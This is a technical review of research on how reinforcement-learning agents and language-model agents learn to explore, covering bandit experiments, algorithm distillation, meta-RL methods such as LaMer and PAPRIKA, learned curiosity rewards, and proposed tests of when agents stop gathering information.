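Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate a whole learning process. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each run, from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones. They then trained the transformer to predict each recorded action from what came before it, by minimising

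L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

summed over all the records. Here aₜ is the action the original learner took, oₜ is what it observed at that moment, and hₜ₋₁ is its history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The loss is low when the transformer gives the recorded action a high probability. Rewards enter only as part of the history, and nothing in the training pushes the transformer to earn more of them.

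A learner tries many actions early in its record and later repeats the ones that worked. To predict both stages, the transformer has to infer from the history how much the learner has learned so far. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context, acts on its own predictions and adds the results to the context. It explores at first because an empty context looks like the start of a record. Once rewards appear, the context looks like a later stage, and the predictions shift towards the actions that earned them.

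For a transformer to learn exploration by copying records, the records have to show learning. On a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls, a transformer that copied UCB's histories reliably learned new bandits of the kind it had trained on. A second transformer copied only experts that already knew their tasks, so its records contained no searching to copy. It did somewhat better than chance but far worse than the first. The context also has to be long enough to show improvement. In one navigation task, a transformer needed two to four episodes of context to become a near-optimal learner.

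In several navigation tasks, the transformer learned from less experience than the algorithm it imitated, partly because that algorithm ran many copies of itself in parallel, which shared what they learned. Each saved record followed only one copy, so it showed faster progress than that copy's own experience could explain, and the transformer imitated the faster pace. Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect by keeping only every tenth episode of a record made without sharing, which also sped up the recorded progress.

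### Copying someone who knows the answer

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. For a bandit, each training example consists of some pulls with their rewards and a label naming the arm with the highest expected reward, which the researchers know because they built the bandit. The transformer learns to predict the label from the pulls, which can be random. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a theoretical study, distinguishes the algorithm that collects the data from the one whose actions the transformer learns to predict. Algorithm Distillation uses one algorithm for both, whereas the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns from the actions of an algorithm that is given the best arm and so never explores.

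The exploration comes from uncertainty about the label. In the earlier bandit with a safe arm and an unknown arm, the unknown arm is best in 30% of tasks. Suppose that before any pulls the transformer gives it a probability p of being best. The expected loss is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.3. An agent that samples its action from this prediction tries the unknown arm 30% of the time until it sees the result, and p then becomes 1 or 0. Thompson sampling does exactly this, because it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best. Lee and colleagues prove a general equivalence, assuming that the transformer fits its training distribution perfectly and that whatever collected the data had no private information about the task. Trained networks may fall short of this, as the transformers that Chen, Du and colleagues tested did.

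Without sampling, an agent would always take the most likely arm, so it would choose the safe one every time and learn nothing. Lee and colleagues' network took the most likely action when it had a fixed set of data to work from, and sampled when it had to collect its own. With sampling, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits over 500 pulls. Lee and colleagues stress that they didn't explicitly train the network to explore, which is true, but its exploration came partly from their decision to sample.

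Training on reward can produce some kinds of exploration that this method cannot. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, the informative arm would never appear as a label, so an accurate predictor would give it zero probability and the agent would never pull it. Algorithm Distillation could learn to pull that arm, but only by copying a learner that already did.

A predictor can still outperform the algorithm that collected its data. Lee and colleagues built bandits in which the arms shared hidden features, so pulling one arm gave information about others. They collected the data with a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The trained transformer clearly outperformed that version and came close to matching an algorithm that was given the features in advance.

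### Copying experiments

Imitation can also teach an agent to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a task much like that of Dasgupta and colleagues, with five variables linked in a new causal graph each episode. An expert set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then made the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. The agent learned only by predicting the expert's actions.

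In every training graph, variable D had no direct or indirect effect on variable E, but in the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent found the new link through its own interventions and used it to get close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones much better than those made by simple rules such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value so far.

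Copying the expert's experiments was easier than copying how the expert used the results, because the expert always tested the variables in order. A harder version of the task had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The agent tested each of those five once, even for combinations missing from its training data. However, it was following the cue and never had to choose a test based on the previous result.

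Dasgupta and colleagues' agents learned from reward, but a fixed plan of this kind could also explain the experiments the agents ran. Someone who saw only the trained agents might not be able to tell which had learned from reward and which from an expert.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It received four worked examples involving two of these features, then a problem involving the third. It could solve the new problem only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Scientific articles and accounts of debugging also describe interventions, results and reasons, so a language model may learn something about experimenting from text before any reward training. Lampinen and colleagues expect models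 that also train through interaction to develop more robust strategies than those that learn only passively.

### Why the origin matters

In imitation learning, an exploratory action counts as correct if the demonstrator took it, whether or not it earned any reward. A network that copied Thompson sampling perfectly would still sometimes try the unknown arm on the last pull, when the information can no longer be used. More imitation would preserve this mistake, while training on total reward would tend to remove it.

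Imitation can also produce exploration where training on reward fails. Norman and Clune's agents mostly took a guaranteed reward instead of exploring because, early in training, they could not yet use what they found. An agent trained by imitation avoids this problem because it only needs a demonstrator that explored.

Imitated exploration is weak evidence that reward creates an information-seeking tendency, because the copier's own results never reinforced its exploration. The exploration may still be good. If the demonstrator explored only when exploring increased its reward, an accurate copier would explore in the same situations.

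Researchers can separate the effects of demonstrations and rewards by first training a model to copy demonstrations, then training it on reward and seeing which parts of its exploration change. Language models and the agents built on them suit this test because their training begins with predicting text.

### How language models explored beforehand

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, without further training. The main bandit had five arms. The best arm paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%.

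A "suffix failure" is a run in which the agent never chooses the best arm after some point. In five of ten runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of 100 pulls. A greedy rule failed this way in 48% of runs, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%. In an experiment with 500 pulls per run, more than 60% of GPT-4's 20 runs were suffix failures.

Reward alone would not have revealed the problem. Over 100 pulls, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB or Thompson sampling, because in some runs it found the best arm by luck and stayed with it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran too few repetitions to separate good methods from bad ones by reward, so they counted suffix failures instead.

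Only GPT-4 explored well on this bandit, and only with a prompt that combined a hint to explore, instructions to reason step by step, and a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward. In a longer test of 40 runs, replacing the summary with a raw list of results raised the failure rate from 3% to 12%. Two other GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures by choosing all the arms about equally often, so they gathered information but made little use of it.

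*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models. In bandits with ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried an average of four arms and the two larger ones tried 6.5. All three tried few new arms after the first ten pulls. When the models did not reason in writing first, they tried about a quarter of the arms.

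The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if its reward was low. It chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining, since other networks trained by imitation show it too. They report that reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and rewards increased exploration, although the models' strategies were still not optimal.

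### One model, four ways of training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared training by imitation with training by reward more directly. They trained several versions each of the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits. In the main setting, the arms' average rewards came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull added noise with the same standard deviation. Before every choice, the model saw how often it had pulled each arm and the arm's average reward so far.

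One version learned by supervised training on about 33,000 examples of UCB's choices, each with the calculation written out. The other three used reinforcement learning with different rewards. The first reward was 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise. The second was the bandit's payout. The third, based on regret, scored each choice from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best, using the arms' true average payouts so that the luck of individual pulls didn't affect the reward.

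Training episodes lasted 50 pulls and test episodes 300. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results in 64 test episodes. The "best-looking" arm is the one with the highest average reward so far.

| Policy | Chose the best arm | Chose the best-looking arm | Episodes that never chose the best arm after pull 50 | The same after pull 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 | 0 |
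| Supervised copy of UCB | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 | 4 |
| Reward for matching UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 5 | 6 |
| Bandit payout | 79.8% | 91.7% | 1 | 3 |
| Regret-based reward | 81.1% | 95.8% | 2 | 4 |
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 2 | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy rule | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 | 16 |

All four kinds of training made the model choose the best arm much more often, and the version rewarded for matching UCB outperformed UCB. But every trained version sometimes abandoned the best arm permanently, which the original model never did. The averages don't show this because they combine a larger group of episodes in which the model nearly always chose the best arm with a smaller group in which it almost never did.

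After pull 50, the highest failure rate among the trained versions was 7.8%, or five of 64 episodes. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. If five failures were distributed at random among the 128 episodes from the original model and this version, all five would fall in the trained version's episodes about 3% of the time. The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

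Chen and colleagues say the trained models as a group are more prone to these failures than standard algorithms such as UCB. The counts support this only for the two versions that learned from UCB, and only weakly, since UCB itself failed in two episodes. The versions trained on the bandit's payout or on regret failed about as often as UCB.

### A formula that gives up on arms

The version rewarded for matching UCB wrote out its reasoning before each choice, and 98% of the time it used a formula slightly different from its teacher's. For an arm with average reward Q and N pulls so far, out of t pulls in total, the two scores are

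UCB: Q + C√(log t / N)

Learned version: Q + C√(log(N + 1) / N)

In UCB, the bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing because t rises with every pull of any arm, and eventually UCB tries the arm again. In the learned formula, the bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it stays fixed while the agent pulls other arms.

Suppose a bandit has two arms and C = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for UCB. The first arm averaged 0.3 over two pulls, and the agent has since been pulling the second, which averages 1.0. UCB gives the first arm a score of about 1.00 at pull 50 and 1.14 at pull 300. After about 150 pulls, that score passes the second arm's, and UCB tries the first arm again. Under the learned formula, the first arm's score stays at 0.67, and the agent never returns to it unless the second arm's average drops to around that level. If the first arm's true average is 1.5, two pulls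 will average 0.3 or less about 4% of the time, and the agent will then keep pulling the worse arm for the rest of the episode.

The model did not follow even this formula exactly. In one printed example, it left out the square root for three of the five arms. When its choice differed from the formula's, it took the best-looking arm more than 86% of the time.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, UCB itself mostly exploits. It took the best-looking arm in 83% of its first 50 pulls, so a model that learned only to pick that arm would already collect most of the reward for matching UCB's choices. Second, the correct formula appeared in the model's reasoning early in training, but often with arithmetic errors that led to unrewarded choices, so training may have discouraged use of the formula.

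This version is a mixed case because it learned from the outcomes of its own choices but was rewarded for agreeing with a teacher. It received no reward for the information it gained by trying an uncertain arm. The model's failures are therefore weak evidence about exploration that agents learn from task reward.

The supervised copy followed UCB more faithfully, but it was fragile outside its training conditions. Its calculation errors jumped at pull 51, the first beyond the length of its training episodes. A copy trained on bandits that paid only 0 or 1 made mistakes in simple sums when a reward was negative. In one such setting, 78% of the time it chose an arm other than the one it had calculated to have the highest score.

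### What reward did to the models' earlier habits

The two versions trained on payout or regret come closest to testing copying followed by reward, because they started with whatever habits the original model had learned mainly from text. In the first 50 pulls, the original 7-billion-parameter model chose the best-looking arm only 49% of the time. Training on payout raised this to 78%, and training on regret raised it to 84%, close to UCB's 83%. Training with reward therefore removed much of the variety in the model's choices. Much of that variety was probably noise, since the original model still passed over the best-looking arm about a third of the time across all 300 pulls.

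The smaller model initially behaved in nearly the opposite way. It chose the arm that looked best 86% of the time in the first 50 pulls, and in eight of 64 episodes it never chose the best arm after pull 50. Training on the payout cut these failures to four, and training on regret cut them to none. Both versions became less greedy early in an episode and more greedy over the whole episode, as a policy that explores for later reward should. But this model acquired good exploration much more easily by copying than by learning from reward. The supervised copy of UCB chose the best arm 81% of the time, while the two versions trained on reward rose from 33% to only 49% and 57%.

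Reward reduced the larger model's scattered choices and increased the smaller one's early exploration, much as Schmied and colleagues report for Gemma, so it did not simply make the models greedier. This is evidence that outcomes can adjust exploration that a model already has, but weaker evidence that they can create exploration in a model that has none.

The training also did little to encourage planning for 300 pulls. Chen and colleagues discounted later rewards by 0.95 per pull in the payout and regret versions, so a reward 50 pulls away counted for about 8% of an immediate one. Giving up on an unpromising arm may have been nearly the right choice under that discount, even though it lost a lot of reward in the longer test.

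A cleaner test would apply the two kinds of learning in sequence. Chen and colleagues trained every version separately from the original model, so none of them copied UCB first and then learned from the bandit's rewards. Researchers could continue training supervised models on reward, using ten-pull bandits for one group and 500-pull bandits for another, with no discounting. If reward training comes to determine how the models explore, the first group should stop retrying neglected arms near the end of an episode, and the second should keep retrying them for much longer. If both groups continue to follow UCB's schedule, their exploration is still mostly copied from UCB.

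## Whether learned exploration carries over to new rewards

Further training shows how reward changes an agent's existing habits. Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and change what is rewarded, to test whether the agent still seeks useful information.

Tests of generalisation differ in how much they change:

| What changes after training | Example |
|---|---|
| A new instance of the same task | Another maze with a hidden red block |
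| A harder version of the task | A larger maze |
| A new reward in the same world | The same mazes, with reward for something other than the block |
| An unrelated task with an unrelated reward | Questioning a witness |

Duan and colleagues tested their maze agent on new mazes, where a fixed search routine can do well. A harder version of the task demands more skill, but the same information is still useful. Only a new reward or an unrelated task can show whether the agent has a general tendency to gather information. These tests are less common. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers have evaluated most reinforcement learning methods for language-model agents mainly on tasks similar to the training ones.

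### What is worth knowing depends on the reward

Suppose an agent can open only one of two doors, and one of them hides a reward of 1. A sign around the corner shows which door to choose, but walking over to read it reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that guesses averages 0.5, while one that reads the sign gets 0.9.

Now suppose the reward changes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing whichever of two buttons matches the colour of a lamp behind a screen. Looking behind the screen reduces the reward by 0.1, as reading the sign does. Looking at the lamp now raises expected reward by a net 0.4, while reading the sign lowers it by 0.1.

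An agent trained only on the doors might have learned to read the sign, or it might have learned to look at whatever is relevant to its goal. Both policies earn 0.9 in every training episode, so the training reward cannot favour either. Training on both the doors and the buttons would favour the second policy, because an agent that always read the sign would have to guess a button and would earn only 0.4 on that task. Some methods tie exploration even more closely to the training reward. DREAM, for example, rewards its exploring policy only for information that the training tasks require.

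### Three attempts at the same problem

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduces LaMer, a method that gives a language-model agent up to three attempts at each problem, stopping when one succeeds. Every attempt starts from the same position. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the reflection and the record of the attempt stay in its context.

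Training credits an action with the later rewards in its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the return from the next attempt and 0.36 times the return from the one after that. It credits the reflection based on the next attempt. No part of the reward is for exploring.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, separately on several environments, including Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated shopping site). The table compares LaMer's success rates with those of GiGPO, the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

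| Method | Attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | First | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| GiGPO | Within three | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| LaMer | First | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| LaMer | Within three | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer led by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) LaMer solved about 40% of the MineSweeper boards on its second attempt after failing them on its first, compared with about 6% for GiGPO.

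Some of that difference may come from variety alone, since an agent that plays differently each time can succeed later without having learned from its failures. But LaMer's results also depended on what it kept in memory. On MineSweeper, it solved 69.5% of boards when it kept only records of earlier attempts, 74.4% with records and reflections, and 80.5% with reflections alone. This comparison did not test LaMer with an empty memory, which would show how much variety contributes.

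LaMer's lower success rate on its first MineSweeper attempt could be because it gave up some immediate reward for information, or because it had less practice at first attempts. The researchers equalised the amount of experience by training LaMer on groups of eight trials of up to three attempts each, and ordinary agents on groups of 24 separate attempts.

The discount of 0.6 also encourages exploration only modestly. Suppose an agent has two attempts and a 50% chance of success on each if it tries to win. Counting only the reward for success, its expected return is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65. Spending the whole first attempt on gathering information would return only 0.6, even if it guaranteed success on the second. With a discount of 0.9, exploring first would return 0.9, compared with 0.725 for trying to win from the start. In the experiments, MineSweeper benefited from a discount of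 about 0.9, while 0.6 worked best on the other two.

A Sokoban agent can improve its score over three attempts without uncovering hidden facts, because the whole board is visible from the start. It can learn from a failed attempt which pushes lead to a dead end.

LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on harder versions of Sokoban and MineSweeper, by about 10 points with the most boxes and about 5 points with the most mines. The agent was still looking for the same kinds of facts, so this is evidence of a more robust skill rather than of a general tendency to gather information.

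### Household tasks the agent had not seen

The researchers tested a larger change in ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. They trained agents on four types of task and held out two others: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and putting away two objects.

| Task type | Prompting only | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
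| Pick up and place (trained) | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine in light (trained) | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place (trained) | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place (trained) | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place (held out) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Place two objects (held out) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 23 and 14 points on the held-out task types. Its training clearly helped with unpractised tasks, but they are a weak test of transfer to new rewards, because the goal changed while the simulated world, the commands and most of what the agent needed to find out stayed the same. An agent that had learned to search cupboards for a mug could use the same search whether it had to heat the mug or cool it.

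LaMer also led by 22 points on cleaning, a task type it had trained on, so its lead on the held-out types may reflect a general advantage at household tasks. Success rates cannot show whether it searched differently when the goal was new.

For more direct evidence of exploration, the researchers sampled several attempts at each problem and measured how widely the agents' sequences of actions varied. LaMer's attempts varied more than those of the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but less than the original model's. LaMer therefore seems to have preserved some of the original variety rather than created more. The original model varied most and succeeded least, so variety alone is a poor measure of useful exploration.

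### From guessing games to a bandit

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tested transfer between tasks with much less in common. They built ten groups of text tasks, including guessing a secret word or city, finding ships or mines on a grid, solving a murder, diagnosing a customer's problem, and identifying the best arm of a bandit.

Tajwar and colleagues' method, PAPRIKA, first has an 8-billion-parameter model play each task at least 20 times, with settings that encourage varied play. The model then learns to reproduce its successful runs, and to prefer its fastest success on a task to a run that failed or took much longer. This falls between imitation and learning from reward, because the model copies complete runs of its own, selected by outcome. They chose this method because it needed less computing power than reinforcement learning on fresh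 attempts, though they expect reinforcement learning would work better.

To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left out one group of tasks at a time, trained the model on the other nine and tested it on the one left out. Training on the other groups raised the model's success rate on the bandit from 42.25% to 62.25%. Success rates also rose on the other held-out groups they present as representative, though only minimally on Mastermind, a code-guessing game. The researchers warn that performance on some groups might not improve, or might even get worse.

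The bandit result is the most striking because no other group closely resembles bandits. For most groups, the training set still contained a similar one, such as Guess My City when Twenty Questions was left out. Training on a similar group did not guarantee success, since the model did not succeed on Mastermind even after training on Wordle.

However, this bandit doesn't test whether the agent will give up reward for information, because the agent is scored only on whether it names the best arm after 20 pulls. The task also doesn't require a clever plan. With five arms, as in the paper's example, pulling each arm four times and naming the one that gave a reward most often would be right about 76% of the time.

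Better format-following could also explain some of the gain. The agent has to put each choice and its final answer in a set format, and a single formatting mistake in 21 turns counts as failure. Suppose a model names the best arm in 77% of the runs it completes. If it breaks the format on 3% of turns, it succeeds in about 41% of all runs, compared with about 62% if it breaks the format on 1% of turns. The other groups could have taught the model to follow similar instructions without improving its exploration. Counting formatting errors separately would show how much they contributed to the difference.

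Although the groups cover different subjects, nearly all of them reward the agent for discovering something hidden within a limited number of turns, so gathering information helps the agent earn reward. PAPRIKA is therefore better evidence that skill at gathering information can carry over than that the habit of gathering it survives when the reward is for something else.

Tajwar and colleagues use "curiosity" to mean gathering only the information needed for the task, whereas some rewards encourage an agent to learn whatever it can. They do not claim to have produced a drive for information.

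Two other papers suggest that what carries over depends heavily on the training environments and objectives. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares training environments for language-model agents and reports that how much information their states contain and how complex the required planning is both matter for transfer to unseen environments. In *State2State* (2026), agents trained in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and then moved to ALFWorld. Reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld's human-written tasks gave limited transfer, while training built around states that an explorer had collected helped more. Random exploration collected more useful states than a strong language model did, and the paper attributes this to the greater depth and diversity of those states.

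### A new reward in the same world

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) was an earlier attempt at broad transfer. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 held-out, hand-written tasks. Both improved with repeated trials. On one task, when AdA had only one or two trials, it tried different combinations of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end.

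The way AdA tries combinations of objects looks like a search it could use for many goals, and the researchers saw it consistently on many held-out tasks. But combining objects matters in the world these tasks came from, so AdA could have learned that trying combinations usually helps there. Its behaviour does not show what it would do if its goal had nothing to do with combining objects.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined new rewards more systematically in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. One of their environments is a grid in which every cell has its own reward, and a hidden rearrangement changes which cells appear to be next to each other. They separately varied the number of arrangements and the number of reward layouts used in training. The agent trained by standard meta-RL had to train on many reward layouts before it did well on new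 ones. However, every layout rewarded the agent for finding the best cell and staying there.

In another experiment, agents learned to control a two-legged walker with 10,000 variations of its body, using only a reward for walking forward. After training, the reward changed to one for walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The standard meta-RL agent did not adapt to any of the new rewards.

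This failure is informative about training on a single reward, but not about exploration in particular. The goal had been the same in every training episode, so the agent had never needed to use its rewards to work out what to do, and had no reason to learn to explore to find out what was rewarded.

Grigsby and colleagues' own method, MetaBFM, learns to pursue many possible rewards before it meets them. It represents each one by a list of weights, z, on features of the agent's situation, φ(s). When the reward changes, it estimates the new weights by minimising

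Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ) · z)²

over the rewards it has received so far. It then acts on weights drawn from its current beliefs, so Thompson sampling supplies exploration that the designers specified. In this mode MetaBFM kept improving on the new walker rewards well beyond the two episodes per trial used in training.

The same network can also run in either of two modes, one that follows reward as standard meta-RL does and one that explores. The researchers trained the exploration mode with an explicit bonus for novel observations and for errors in predicting what happens next.

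Their closest test of a swapped reward used a robot arm in 50 tabletop environments, 45 of them from training. They kept the objects and physics the same but replaced each task's reward with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. The reward increased as the gripper got closer, with a bonus within 5 centimetres. The reward-following and exploration modes both succeeded about as often as chance, but the mode that estimated the reward's weights improved over repeated episodes.

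The exploration mode kept moving the gripper to new areas of the table, while the reward-following mode largely repeated its first attempt. Visiting new places is evidently not enough if the agent can't use what it finds there. Grigsby and colleagues do not say whether they measured this coverage under the new reward, and the robot results come from a single training run. The exploration mode is also poor evidence about exploration learned from task reward, because it received a bonus.

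### Exploration stored as a reward

Exploration can also carry over when researchers transfer a reward for exploring instead of a trained policy. A new agent then learns from that reward in its own environment.

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for short programs that calculate a curiosity reward. They argued that meta-RL methods that transfer network weights had generalised only between very similar tasks. A program can adapt more easily because it can use one kind of network when the agent sees images and another when it receives a list of numbers.

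"Meta-learning curiosity algorithms" (Alet et al., 2020) searches for programs that reward an agent for exploring. Limiting each program to seven operations left about 52,000 candidates after duplicates and obvious failures were removed. Alet et al. tried half of them in a simple grid world and scored each by how many different cells the agent visited. The best program trains a network to predict the agent's action from the situation that follows it. The agent earns a high exploration reward when the network's prediction changes a lot from one situation to the next.

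Alet and colleagues then tested 2,000 of the programs on two quite different control problems, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum. More than 90% of the programs that had done significantly well in the grid also did well on each of these problems. They tested the best 16 on two simulated robots, an ant and a one-legged hopper, and compared those programs with three published exploration methods and with uninformative rewards such as random noise. The ranges show one standard deviation around the mean reward.

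| Reward for exploring | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Published methods | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The programs did about as well as the published methods in worlds that were not used in the search. They transferred much more broadly than any of the trained policies, but only the programs carried over, and each new agent still had to learn how to act, over as many as 500,000 steps on the robots. The search also selected programs for how widely their agents explored, so the exploration did not arise from task reward.

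Alet and colleagues did not let the exploration reward compete with the task indefinitely. If i is the exploration reward, r the task reward, and t/T the fraction of the agent's lifetime that has passed, the agent receives

[(1 + i − t/T) i + (t/T) r] / (1 + i)

When i is 0.1 and r is 1, the formula gives 0.1 at the start, all for exploring, and about 0.92 at the end, nearly all for the task. The researchers found the formula in a separate search on the spacecraft problem.

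In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) learned a reward by adjusting it according to how it affected an agent's learning. The learned rewards encouraged agents to explore uncertain states and to use what they had learned over many episodes. The rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and when the environment's dynamics changed. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a reward captures what an agent should strive for, while a policy captures how it should behave.

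But these learned rewards depended on the task. A reward that directs agents towards whatever is uncertain and useful in one task can help a new agent with that task, but misdirect it when something else is rewarded. Both studies show that an incentive to explore can be stored and reused, but neither shows that a policy trained on ordinary rewards acquires one.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train an agent on task reward alone, then replace that reward with an unrelated one in the same world. It would measure what the agent investigates before it receives any reward from the new task. No experiment with all of these features seems to have been published by October 2026.

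The room with the sign and the lamp would be enough for a small version. Researchers could add a hidden clock that affects neither task, train an agent on the doors, and then switch the reward to the buttons. What the agent pays to look at first would help show what it had learned:

| What the agent learned | Reads the sign | Looks at the lamp | Looks at the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed routine | Yes | No | No |
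| To seek information relevant to its goal | No | Yes | No |
| To look at whatever is hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent would have to know that its goal had changed. Otherwise, its weights and observations would be the same as before, so it would have no basis for acting differently until it received a reward or failed to receive one. A language-model agent could read the new goal. A smaller network would need a description of the goal as an input, and would have to train on enough different goals to learn what the descriptions meant. The test goal would also have to depend on facts that no training goal had depended on.

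Measuring the first few actions is important because a higher final score would not show whether the agent looked for information on purpose or found the new reward by luck and then adapted well.

The test also needs a comparison agent trained in the same room with the sign in plain view. That agent would learn to move around and open doors but would never have to give anything up for information. If it looked at the lamp just as often when the reward changed, learning to give something up for information in the first task would not explain the behaviour. With language models, the researchers should also test the original model, which may already have learned from text that a person who has to match a lamp should look at it.

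*Look Before You Leap* (2026) comes close to measuring exploration before reward. It studied language-model agents that had a separate phase for exploring before they carried out a task. Agents trained only on task reward mostly gained little from that phase or did worse with it, while agents trained with an added reward for exploring gained consistently in three environments. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary task training reliably produces a general habit of useful exploration. The implications are less clear for meta-RL agents such as LaMer, whose training gives credit for information that becomes useful only in a later attempt.

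## Whether information-gathering stops once the question is settled

An agent that looks for useful information in a new task should stop looking once it has found it. In the bandit with a safe arm that gives 0.5 and an unknown arm that gives 1 or 0, one pull of the unknown arm shows which arm is better, so nothing the agent sees afterwards could change its choice.

Training on reward favours stopping once the question is settled if looking further reduces reward, takes time or means missing a pull. If looking has none of these effects, training favours neither stopping nor continuing.

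Agents can also stop exploring too soon, as some bandit agents did when they abandoned the best arm. Stopping is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless researchers know why the agent stopped.

### Four reasons for stopping

Suppose the agent can inspect the unknown arm before it starts pulling. Each look reduces its total reward by 0.01, and one look shows whether the arm gives 1 or 0. The agent looks once and then pulls the better arm ten times. It would earn the same reward whether it stopped looking because it had no uncertainty left, because nothing else it could learn would change its choice, because it was allowed only one look, or because it had learned to always look once.

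Researchers could separate them by changing the task:

- They could tell the agent the answer at the start. An agent that has learned to look once would look anyway.
- They could lengthen the horizon by allowing two looks. An agent that searches until its budget runs out would use both. The number of pulls should stay the same, because information is worth more when the agent has more pulls left.
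- They could make looking free and leave an irrelevant detail unknown. For example, a bad arm might give either 0 or 0.2, and a free second look would show which. The safe arm is better in both cases, so only an agent that wants to remove all uncertainty, or to use every look it can get, would check.
- They could redraw the unknown arm after the agent has settled, and flash a light to signal the change. The agent would need to have learned in training what the light means.

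| Why the agent stopped | Looks when told the answer | Looks twice if allowed | Checks an irrelevant detail for free | Looks again after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty left | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choice already settled | No | No | No | Yes |
| Budget used up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a new budget |
| Fixed length of search | Yes | No | No | No |

A return-maximising agent stops gathering information once its choice is settled. But if checks carry no penalty, it loses no return by checking an irrelevant detail, so a penalty of 0.001 per check would give a clearer result than no penalty.

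Denil and colleagues' agents poked blocks for longer when the blocks were close in mass, so neither a fixed length of search nor a budget explains when they stopped. They may have stopped because they were certain or because more pokes were not worth the delay.

### Experiments that end with the answer

Many tasks for language-model agents, like the block task, end when the agent answers. *CaRT* (2025), a method for teaching agents when they know enough, has the agent choose at each step whether to continue or to stop and answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) models research as a series of searches under a budget, and the agent answers when it stops searching. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), the agent receives its reward when it commits to an answer. LaMer's agents get no further attempts once they succeed.

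In these designs, answering also ends the search, so even an agent with a strong tendency to keep searching has no chance to do so after it answers. Researchers can study only the searches before the answer, and have to work out which of them came after the agent had enough evidence. A more revealing design would let the agent submit an answer it couldn't change, then leave the search tool available for another 20 steps with a small penalty for using it.

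### Rewards for surprise

An agent that receives a bonus for surprise may never have a reason to stop observing. Suppose the bonus is −log₂ p for an event to which the agent assigned probability p. Each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair then earns 1 bit, even though the agent learns nothing about the coin. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching tosses forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 bits.

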